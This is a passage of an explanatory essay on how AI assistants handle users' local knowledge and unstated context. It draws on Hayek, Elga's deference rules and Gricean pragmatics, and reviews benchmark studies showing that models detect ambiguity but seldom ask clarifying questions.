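# Deferring to a User's Local Knowledge and Unstated Context

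## What users know that an AI cannot see

People who ask an AI assistant for help usually know things about their own situation that the assistant does not. A programmer knows why an odd-looking piece of code is there, a patient knows what the pain feels like, and an employee knows how the office actually runs. The assistant often has far more general knowledge of programming, medicine or employment law than the person asking. Deferring to a user's local knowledge means relying on the user for the facts of the situation. It is hard to decide which facts to accept on the user's word, what to do about facts the user left out, and when to trust the user's conclusions less than the user's facts.

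An employee asks an assistant whether to report a manager to human resources for fraud. The manager has claimed £640 for dinner with a client. Company policy requires written approval in advance for anything above £200, and the employee has found none in the shared folder. On those facts, a careful adviser might well say yes. But at this firm, the finance director approves client dinners verbally at the Monday meeting, and the forms follow at the end of the month. This practice isn't written down anywhere, and although the employee has sat through many of those meetings, they haven't connected them with the missing form. Given the practice, the claim is probably routine, and reporting it would be unfair to the manager and embarrassing for the employee.

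The employee's knowledge of the Monday meetings is local knowledge, meaning what a person knows about a particular place, system, body or set of circumstances from being in it. It is also unstated context, because it affects the right answer but is not in the request. Economists would call it private information, which one party to a decision has and the other cannot observe. These labels do not always apply together. If the expenses policy is in a folder that the assistant can open, and the employee forgets to mention it, the policy is unstated but not private. If the employee adds that the finance director usually says yes on Mondays, the practice is no longer unstated, but it is still private because the assistant cannot observe the meetings. Assistants can have private information too, since the companies that deploy them often give them instructions that users never see.

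### Kinds of gap

An assistant's ability to fill a gap in what it knows depends partly on the kind of fact that is missing and partly on whether that information exists anywhere besides the user's memory.

How much an assistant can learn about a user's surroundings depends largely on what it can access. An assistant with permission to read the firm's files could find the policy and last year's claims. It might also find a run of approvals dated after the dinners they cover, which would hint at the practice. The practice itself isn't recorded in any file, so the assistant can learn it only from the employee or a colleague. The employee may not know whether the finance director approved this particular dinner, in which case the assistant can't find out by asking them.

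An assistant can learn about most of a user's bodily states only by being told. Medical records and wearable devices supply some measurements, but no record contains what a pain feels like today. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing people have when they report such things. But people also can't feel much of what happens in their bodies. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no sensation, so a patient can only guess at it until someone measures it.

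The employee's aims matter as much as the facts. One person in that position may want the manager disciplined, another may want protection in case of an audit, and a third may want to be told it is fine to stop worrying. Saved notes from earlier conversations may hold clues, but usually only the user can say what they want, and sometimes they have not yet decided.

Tacit know-how is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a senior bookkeeper's knack for spotting the odd claim in a long list. An assistant can easily look up general accounts of bookkeeping, and the bookkeeper can point to examples, but the assistant cannot learn the rest of the skill from these, even though the bookkeeper in a sense knows it.

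A model's training data ends at some date, so it doesn't cover later events. If the tax authority changed its rules on client entertainment last month, an assistant with a search tool can look that up, but the user has to tell it what someone said at yesterday's meeting. Neither the assistant nor the user has access to a decision that the board made this morning and has not announced.

### Hayek and Polanyi

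*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is a well-known source in economics for the idea that such knowledge is hard to collect. It argues against central planning on the ground that no single mind ever holds all the facts a planner would need. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that practically every individual has some advantage over everyone else in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's everyday examples include knowing about a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption in supplies, or the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers from which a shipper earns a living. Hayek also applied the point to people's aims, writing of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

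Hayek argued that this knowledge can't all be sent to a central planner, partly because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may decide the case. Circumstances also change, and managers make new arrangements every day in response to things nobody knew the day before. Both points apply fairly well to a language model. Training on thousands of company handbooks gives it a decent picture of how firms usually approve expenses, but not of what happens on Mondays at the user's firm. Hayek also complained that people regard this sort of knowledge with a kind of contempt. That may be part of why users leave it out, since the finance director's habits hardly feel like information.

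Hayek thought the person on the spot cannot decide "solely on the basis of his limited but intimate ..." and also needs outside information to fit the decision into the wider pattern. In a market, prices supply that information. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to learn only that it now costs more, not whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. The parallel with an employee and an assistant is loose, because no price passes between them and because Hayek was asking who should plan an economy, whereas the employee will make the decision about human resources whoever gives the advice. But the two cases are alike in how little information has to be passed on. One sentence telling the assistant that a spoken yes counts at this firm would be enough, without the firm's history or the finance director's reasons.

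Hayek's shipper could presumably explain the trade to anyone who asked, but some knowledge is harder to pass on. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi added that the police had found a way to get at some of this knowledge by showing witnesses pictures of noses and mouths to choose from. An assistant can do something similar by showing two or three drafts to a user who can't describe the one they want.

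### Database experts and analyst experts

To defer is to adopt another's report or judgement on a matter because they are better placed to know it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI systems as authorities, uses a definition from the philosopher Jäger, in which one party is an epistemic authority for another when the second correctly believes that the first has superior knowledge in a specific domain at a given time, relative to a goal such as forming true beliefs. Unlike an expert, who must meet an absolute standard, an authority only needs to know more than the party deferring. A user can therefore be an authority for an AI, as well as the reverse. An employee two months into a first job may not be an expert in anything but may still be an authority for the assistant on what happens at their workplace on Mondays.

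Someone can be better placed than others because they have more information, or because they are better at judging what given information shows. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first a database expert and the second an analyst expert. The terms come from *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004), which is about objective chance and the principle that connects it to rational degrees of belief. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) separates deference to an adviser's information from deference to her judgement, and gives rules that closely fit Hall's two roles.

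Elga's adviser is a weather forecaster. Let P stand for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the forecaster's, and H for the claim in question, say that it will rain. Suppose the forecaster has all the listener's information and more. Then the rule is

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

A listener who learns that a database expert gives rain a 60% chance should give it 60% too, provided the expert can make sense of her data. Elga's example of someone who fails this condition is a forecaster who has plenty of meteorological data but is dead drunk.

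Now suppose that the listener knows something the forecaster doesn't, having secretly seeded the clouds. Her probability for rain is 5%. It would be silly to adopt that figure, and wasteful to ignore her, since she still understands weather much better than the listener does. The listener should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding:

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the listener's extra information. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru, and the same rule applies to an analyst expert. He also thinks complete deference of either sort is rarely reasonable. If a forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, for example, the listener should conclude only that something is wrong with her.

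Like the cloud-seeder, the employee knows something relevant that the assistant does not. The employee needs the assistant's probability that the manager did something wrong given the Monday practice, P′(H | X), but a direct answer to the request as written gives the probability without that information, P′(H). On the Monday practice itself, the assistant defers to the employee, who is the database expert because they have the information the assistant lacks.

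A proposal in Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, shows how the assistant could use the employee's report. The listener sets the probability of the reported fact to whatever the expert says, and then adjusts other beliefs to fit while leaving the conditional ones alone. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the assistant puts wrongdoing at 10% if spoken approval is normal at the firm and at 70% if it isn't. Before hearing anything about the matter it gives such a practice a 20% chance, so its probability of wrongdoing is

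(0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.58

The employee then reports being 90% sure that the practice exists. The assistant adopts the 90%, and the sum becomes

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.16

The answer has changed from "probably wrong" to "probably fine", but the 10% and the 70% have stayed the same. They are the assistant's judgement of what would follow in each situation, and the employee's report contains no evidence about either figure.

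This calculation is too generous to the assistant, because a starting figure of 20% makes sense only if the assistant had already considered the possibility. Roussos makes a similar complaint about the standard model of deference, which requires the listener to have a prior opinion about anything an expert might report. Someone whose weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London has quite possibly never thought about hurricanes there. An assistant may well never have considered an unwritten habit at one firm's Monday meeting.

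The employee's authority on X does not extend to H. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that people defer to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Its test for deference on a question is whether one would prefer to hand over any decision whose outcome depends on that question, such as a bet on the answer. By this test, the assistant should let the employee place the bets on whether the finance director gives spoken approvals, but place its own on whether a missing form amounts to fraud. The test also has an advantage over the plain form of the database rule above, which cannot hold for experts who may be unsure that they deserve deference. A new employee might well know more about the office than the assistant does and still be unsure of that.

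The roles can also reverse, with the assistant as the database expert and the user as the analyst. Suppose an internal auditor with twenty years' experience gives an assistant three years of the firm's expense claims, some forty thousand lines. The assistant reads them all and finds that one manager's dinners cluster just below £200. The auditor has read perhaps a few hundred lines, but is the better judge of whether a cluster like that points to split bills or to people ordering up to the limit. Something similar happens when users forget. Elga discusses Joe, who had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. If an employee describes a March meeting to an assistant that keeps notes, by November the assistant could have a better record of that account than the employee does.

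### Four ways to answer

An assistant that has not been told about the Monday meetings can still answer the original request in several ways, and AI developers publish rules relevant to that choice.

An AI assistant can make a silent assumption, an unstated guess about the user's situation that shapes its answer. For example, it might tell an employee, "Yes, report it to human resources, and attach the policy and a copy of the claim." This reply assumes that approval at the firm always comes in writing, but the employee cannot tell that the assistant has assumed this.

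It can put a clarifying question: "Does anyone at your firm approve client dinners in person and leave the paperwork until later?"

An AI can give conditional advice that covers both possibilities without first asking which is true: "If client dinners are sometimes approved verbally, I'd check with finance first; if approval always comes in writing, I'd raise the issue with human resources."

Or the assistant can disagree: "I don't think you can call this fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty and a missing form doesn't show any." Here the assistant accepts everything the employee reported about the dinner, the policy and the empty folder, and disputes only the conclusion.

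## Noticing that a fact is missing

An assistant can ask about the Monday meetings, or give advice that allows for them, only if it notices that approval might happen somewhere other than in the shared folder. Otherwise it will probably make an assumption without saying so, because a language model can write a fluent reply to almost any request. The employee's message mentions a claim, a policy and a folder, and it reads like a complete account, with nothing like the empty box on a paper form to indicate that a fact is missing.

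### Comparing answers across situations

An assistant can look for a missing fact by listing the situations the user might be in, answering the request for each, and checking whether the answers differ. Suppose a traveller writes, "I've got twelve minutes to change trains in Birmingham. Is that enough?" The assistant starts by listing what the traveller hasn't mentioned. The ticket might be valid on any train that day, or only on the one booked. The second train might be the last of the night. The traveller might use a wheelchair and need staff to bring a ramp. They might be sitting in first class or standard.

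Next, the assistant works out its answer for each case. With a flexible ticket and plenty of later trains, twelve minutes is fine, since missing the connection would only mean a wait. If the ticket is good for one train only, or there is no later train, the traveller should probably set off earlier. A wheelchair user should arrange the ramp in advance and find out how long the station needs. The class of ticket doesn't affect the advice, so the assistant can ignore it. The other three facts matter because they change the advice. Whether to ask about any of them is a separate decision, which depends on how much of a burden the question would be.

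Researchers have mostly studied how to detect missing facts by using factual questions, where they can check the answers. For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the parts of the dataset they checked most carefully, over half the questions had more than one plausible answer. They sorted 100 examples by type of ambiguity, with some examples fitting several types. In 39%, it was unclear which event the question meant, such as the informal or the legal wedding of two television characters. In 27%, a property was left open, such as whether an episode count includes the bonus episode, and 23% used a name that fits more than one person or thing. Some questions were unclear about the kind of answer wanted, such as a band or its lead singer (16%), or about the date (13%),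 and 3% combined two questions.

Many of these ambiguities can't be seen in the question. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" looks clear until one reads that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. The traveller's question is a bit different because its wording has only one meaning, but a fact is missing. In both cases, someone has to know about the alternatives to notice the gap.

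Differing answers don't always mean that a fact is missing. A model can correctly say that the Colosseum is in Rome, in Italy or in Europe, but whether the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi or Atlanta depends on which Georgia the user means. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, therefore count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. By that standard, 206 of the AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged are not ambiguous. The rule works less well for advice. Lee and colleagues class "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because the usual tips are compatible with one another, yet the best tips for someone who shares the desk may be useless to someone who doesn't. For advice, the comparison should be between the best answers for each situation.

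### Measuring the disagreement

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this sort of comparison into a measurement, which they presented at a conference in 2024. Given a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", one model writes a set of clarifications ("This country" refers to the US, and so on). A model then answers the question several times with each clarification attached. Let X be the request, C the clarification and Y the answer. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are: it is zero if the answer is always the same, and one bit if two answers are equally likely. Then

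Entropy(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average over C of Entropy(Y | X, C)

The mutual information I(Y; C | X) is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which clarification is right. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the model has that clarification.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split is useful. Suppose the two kinds of train ticket are equally likely, and the model's answer is "yes, that's enough" 95% of the time for a flexible ticket and 5% of the time for a fixed one. Overall, the answer is yes half the time, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Learning the ticket type would reduce it to about 0.29 bits, so the missing fact accounts for the other 0.71. Now suppose the model has no information about the station, and its answer is yes half the time for either ticket. The total is still one bit, but none of it comes from the ticket. Asking the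 traveller about the ticket wouldn't help, so the assistant should look up the station instead.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA. They measured how often it would rank a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored 72%, compared with 55% when the model simply rated how ambiguous each question was. The score rose to 90% when they replaced the machine-written clarifications with the human annotators' own. So the weak step was generating the clarifications, while comparing the answers afterwards worked fairly well.

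That weakness arises because a model can't compare answers it doesn't know. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only those a particular model can reach. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one of the films has no second answer to compare. They tested models up to GPT-5.5, and even the strongest could reach noticeably fewer answers than the annotators had listed. Most earlier detectors did little better than chance at predicting whether a given model knew several answers.

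Tang and colleagues propose that a model should clarify if it knows several valid answers, answer if it knows one, and abstain if it knows none. This seems reasonable for film trivia, but it is risky for the expenses claim, because an assistant that doesn't think of spoken approval will find only one answer, "report it", and won't ask for clarification. To consider the possibility, the assistant only needs to know that some firms approve spending verbally, not what this firm does on Mondays.

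### Uncertainty about the request and about the action

Multi-sample methods like these are slow and use a lot of compute for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Having the agent state its confidence before each step takes less compute, but a single figure doesn't distinguish between two problems. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because four hundred shirts match the description, or because the user never gave a size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent separately report its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

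Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the tasks. A shopping request might lose the words "black" and "leather", while a household task might become "put something in container". Matsnev scored the results by F1, which combines the share of an agent's clarifying questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks it caught. On the household tasks, the two-figure method beat the plain single-figure method by 73% on average.

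The absolute scores are less impressive. With half the tasks incomplete, an agent that always asked for clarification would have an F1 of about 0.67. The new method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. F1 penalises constant asking less than a real user would, so this comparison is a little harsh, but it suggests that detection was still poor. GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the incomplete household tasks and only about 11% of the incomplete shopping ones, perhaps because "put something in container" is visibly odd, whereas a request for a jacket under a certain price looks like any other. The extra self-assessment also seems to have reduced average task success, from 28.6% with the single figure to 27.0% with two.

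### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Even a model that can detect a gap may not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. The models had to answer each question in one condition and judge whether it was ambiguous in another. A further model, GPT-5 nano, then sorted the answers from the first condition by whether they contained a clarifying question.

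Results for six of the ten models, without any supporting documents:

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led the model to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
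| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Eight of the ten models recognised at least 60% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie describe this as a gap between what models know and what they show. The gap is real, but "know" seems too strong given the figures in the middle column. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, so it could barely tell the two apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with differences of about 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most, asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

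The models asked even less when Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and no model's rate rose. Ideally the passages would have led the models to ask more, since the human annotators discovered many of the ambiguities by reading Wikipedia. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages mainly as a sign that the question had an answer. For some models, the results in the judging condition fit this explanation. With passages, GPT-4o became much better at recognising clear questions and much worse at recognising ambiguous ones, as if it had become readier to call any question clear. An assistant that opens the firm's expenses policy could easily go wrong in the same way, because the policy's requirement for written approval seems to settle the matter even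 though the policy contains nothing about Mondays.

These were old models by May 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on newer ones. The closest study is *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 talk to a simulated user with one particular meaning in mind. Without special instructions, both models still tended to answer AmbigQA questions straight away, averaging 0.88 and 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. The paper doesn't report how often the models asked for clarification, so we can't compare them with the 5%.

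Newer agents sometimes ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on incomplete tasks at a simulated company and had a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Having the tool may have reminded the models to ask, and a long office task offers more chances to ask than a trivia question does. More reasoning doesn't seem to help. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), it didn't lead models to ask more about ambiguous programming requirements.

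### Naming the missing fact

A model can notice that something is missing without knowing what it is. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that exactly one more fact would make solvable. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The answer is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, which nobody can compute without x₀, the number she started with. Li and colleagues call such a problem underspecified rather than ambiguous, because it has only one reading but doesn't give enough information to solve it. The model gets a list of possible questions and has to pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable.

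On school mathematics, OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question to ask 98% of the time when problems were written as equations and 91% when they were word problems. It scored 50% on logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits and 42% on planning problems about stacking blocks, where the best model scored 47%. A simple search program found the right question in over 90% of both the logic and planning problems, so they contained the information needed to choose it.

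To check whether the models just couldn't do the puzzles, Li and colleagues restored the missing facts and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved a completed version of 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems, but it chose the right question for only 54% of those. On the logic problems, the filter made almost no difference to any model. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the logic answers are true or false and a model had to solve only one of several completed versions, so it would often pass the filter by guessing.

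In a separate test, the models could reply "not sure" if a problem was incomplete. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4o said "not sure" for 0.7% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6%. The ability to tell whether something was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to say what it was. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better on the puzzles. But QuestBench gives the model a list of candidate questions, whereas an assistant reading the employee's message would have to think of the right one unaided.

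### Does training discourage questions?

Su and Cardie blame the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more common. If raters prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, the model will learn to answer even when it could have recognised the ambiguity. This is plausible, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training encourages overconfidence. But Su and Cardie compared finished models and did no training, so their results can't show what caused this behaviour.

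Other explanations fit too. Their answering condition told the models to answer and did not invite questions, while the judging condition listed several ways a question can be ambiguous. Models might also pick up the habit of answering without asking before any human rates them, from text in which answers usually follow questions. Dutta and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 to ask when a question is ambiguous cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, though it then often repeated itself or asked about irrelevant things. So the model has at least some of the ability but doesn't use it by default, which all of these explanations predict.

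A better test would follow one model through its training and use the same neutral prompt at each stage to measure how often it recognizes that a fact is missing and how often it asks for it. If training rewards cause the model not to ask, asking should fall during reinforcement learning while recognition holds steady. If the model hardly ever asked before that, the habit of not asking came from somewhere else. Researchers could also train two copies from the same starting point, one with raters who see only the first reply and the other with raters who see how the whole conversation turned out. A rise in useful questions in the second copy would show that rewards can change the habit, but only the stage-by-stage measurements could show that rewards caused it.

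## Working out unstated context from what a user says

An assistant that notices a missing fact can often infer it instead of asking, as people routinely do with each other. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Purver (2004), who found requests for clarification in only about 3.5% of turns in a collection of British conversations. Listeners fill most gaps themselves, and philosophers and psychologists have described several ways they do it.

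### How people convey more than they say

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and that cooperative speakers roughly follow four maxims. They give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and speak clearly (manner). Suppose a user writes, "My laptop won't connect to the wifi. My phone's fine." The second sentence is relevant only if it means that the phone connects to the same network, so the assistant can conclude that the router is probably working. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating it. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, for example by adding, "though it might be using mobile data."

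Implicatures depend on the common ground, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term for what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept. He modelled it with a context set C, which contains every possible situation that fits the common ground. When someone makes an assertion and nobody objects, the parties discard the situations in which it is false, so the new context set is C ∩ P, where P is the set of situations in which the assertion is true. Suppose a user has told an assistant that they are taking two children camping in Wales in April, and then asks, "Will the small tent do?" The earlier statements have ruled out a solo trip in August. But the user may think they have also mentioned that the tent sleeps two, when they said so in a different chat. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls this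 mistake common-ground overestimation.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how things enter the common ground in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod or a fitting reply. This process, called grounding, is complete when there is enough evidence for the current purpose. A user following a recipe might write, "So I freeze the dough before I shape it?" The question shows the assistant how the user understood an instruction, so the assistant can confirm or correct that understanding. A user who just writes "thanks" gives much weaker evidence. Grounding doesn't make an answer correct. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who have answered an assistant's clarifying questions may feel better understood, and so check its answer less carefully even when it contains errors.

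The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that speakers can also add to the common ground without presenting anything for acceptance. For example, the message "My ex's solicitor has sent another letter. Do I have to reply?" presupposes that the user has an ex, that the ex has a solicitor, and that there was an earlier letter. The assistant knew none of this, but it can start taking it all for granted without querying each point, a process Lewis called accommodation. This works well unless a presupposition is false, in which case the assistant may need to correct it.

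### What silence shows

Grice's maxim of quantity suggests that if a user doesn't mention something, there was probably nothing worth mentioning. Bayes' theorem gives the weight this inference deserves.

Suppose a programmer asks, "How do I undo my last commit?" A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. It stays on the programmer's computer until they push it, or upload it to a copy that colleagues share. The programmer hasn't said whether they pushed the commit, and the answer depends on it. They can erase a commit they haven't pushed, but colleagues may have built on one they have, so it is usually safer to add a new commit that reverses the changes.

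With invented numbers, say that 60% of people who ask this question haven't pushed. Half of those who have pushed would say so, and the other half stay silent. Of those who haven't pushed, 95% stay silent, since people seldom report things they haven't done. Then

P(not pushed | silent) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.57 / 0.77 ≈ 0.74

The programmer's silence has raised the probability from 0.6 to about 0.74, entirely because of the difference between 95% and 50%. Programmers who don't know that pushing matters have little reason to mention it either way. If 93% of them stay silent after pushing, the same calculation gives 0.57 / 0.942, or about 0.605, so their silence barely changes the probability.

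The assistant usually can't be sure whether a user knows that pushing matters. If one programmer in five knows, about 84% of those who have pushed won't mention it, so silence raises the probability that the user hasn't pushed only to 0.63. A message full of Git jargon would justify a higher probability, because its writer would probably have mentioned a push.

So a user's silence about a fact is informative only to the extent that they knew it was relevant. This is awkward for an assistant because beginners, who often need the most help, are the least likely to know which facts are relevant. The employee with the expenses question didn't realise that the Monday meetings mattered, so the assistant can't infer from their silence that the firm always requires written approval.

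### Cues in the message and its history

An assistant usually has some evidence of what a user has left unstated. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to consider contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history as well as the literal wording. For instance, a user who pastes in an error message without a question probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix.

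Pasted material can contain facts that the user didn't think to mention. An error message may include the software version, the operating system and the names of the user's folders. Vocabulary is less reliable evidence of a user's background. Someone who writes "MI" instead of "heart attack" might be a doctor, or might have copied the term from a hospital discharge note.

Earlier turns also help, as long as they still apply. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies, while considering how much time has passed. If a user plans a dinner for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for a dessert ten minutes later, the dessert should probably be nut-free. If the user asks two months later, it may be for somebody else. Some assistants also store notes from previous conversations, which gives them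 more history to use but makes it harder to tell what still applies.

When the cues don't show what users want, the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to assume they want roughly what an average, reasonable person would, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This default works better for ordinary preferences than for facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation".

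In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks, "Is the tooth fairy real?" OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. It counts a flat no as a violation because the user might be a parent listening with a child, or someone tinkering with the model.

When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, it is much more likely that a child is involved, even if the message doesn't mention one, because most adults who have heard of the tooth fairy already know the answer. A flat no could spoil the story for a child, while an adult who is testing the assistant loses little by getting a vague reply. Unusually, the assistant can't disclose its guess, because explaining that it is being vague in case a child is listening would give the secret away.

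The coy reply still won't help some people. In Spain a mouse traditionally collects children's teeth, so an adult who grew up there might sincerely want to know what the tooth fairy is and would have to ask again.

### How well models read implied meaning

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better models do when someone spells out the missing context. The researchers collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to make it explicit, and human annotators checked the rewrites. For example, one user had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this". GPT-5.1 replaced "this" with a description of the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

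GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.5% to 56.7%, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Search is of limited use to a model that hasn't worked out what "this" refers to, and giving GPT-5 a web search tool added 7.6 points on the original questions, less than the 9.6 points from rewriting them.

Besides stating the user's intention, the rewrites identified what was in the picture. A question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one about a particular quest in the game *Genshin Impact*, so the model no longer had to recognise the game from the picture. Some of the gain therefore came from telling the model what the picture showed. The rewriters could supply this context only because they could find it in the picture or on the web, which they could not have done for the Monday meetings.

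Text-only tests also find that models miss things people understand. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that cancels it. In one, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This implies that Bo could buy them, but Aya then cancels the implication by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now.

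On invented exchanges like this, GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implicatures, compared with 91% for people. On 50 implicatures from real telephone conversations, people recognised 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. The other leading models in the test did worse than guessing. With only 50 examples, 60% is five more correct answers than guessing would give, so the ranking of the models isn't very reliable. Some of the models' successes are also doubtful, because two models correctly judged every case in which "some" implied "not all" even when they weren't given the sentence containing "some".

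Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its view after 96% of irrelevant remarks, but updated correctly after only 32% of cancelling remarks and 32% of strengthening ones. The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. A model gets credit for a cancellation only if it first recognised the implicature, which models often failed to do, and a model that is already certain can't become more certain after supporting evidence. Still, an assistant that is slow to revise would be a problem for the user with the laptop, who may realise two messages later that the phone was on mobile data all along.

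### Reading too much into thin cues

Models can also infer more than the evidence supports. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave twelve models a question, a short description of the scene and five possible meanings. In one scene, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling "confidently" offers to carry some. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The paper found that models repeatedly inferred hostility from a single detail like this, whereas people were more charitable unless they had clear evidence.

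On the 400 hardest questions, the best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time, while individual people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose many of these questions because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversation. Prompts that discouraged reading too much into a statement, or that guided the model through a cooperative listener's reasoning, helped weaker models but made little difference to larger ones. With these prompts, GPT-5 nano's score on the full set of questions rose from 41% to 73%.

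An assistant that put this much weight on a user's name or spelling would end up stereotyping people. Suppose a user asks in clumsy English how to undo a commit, and the assistant decides they are a beginner. They could just as well be a senior engineer who normally works in Portuguese. Plenty of experts write clumsy English, so it should barely change the assistant's estimate of how much the user knows about Git. Even correct guesses can be unwelcome. Arai and Ren warn that models with better inference could work out sensitive facts about people from innocuous conversations.

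### Stale notes and invented agreements

Stored memory can go out of date. A user who mentioned training for a marathon in March may have injured a knee in June without telling the assistant, which might then suggest a long run in July. The user's silence is again weak evidence that the stored information is still accurate, because people have no reason to correct old information they don't know the assistant is using.

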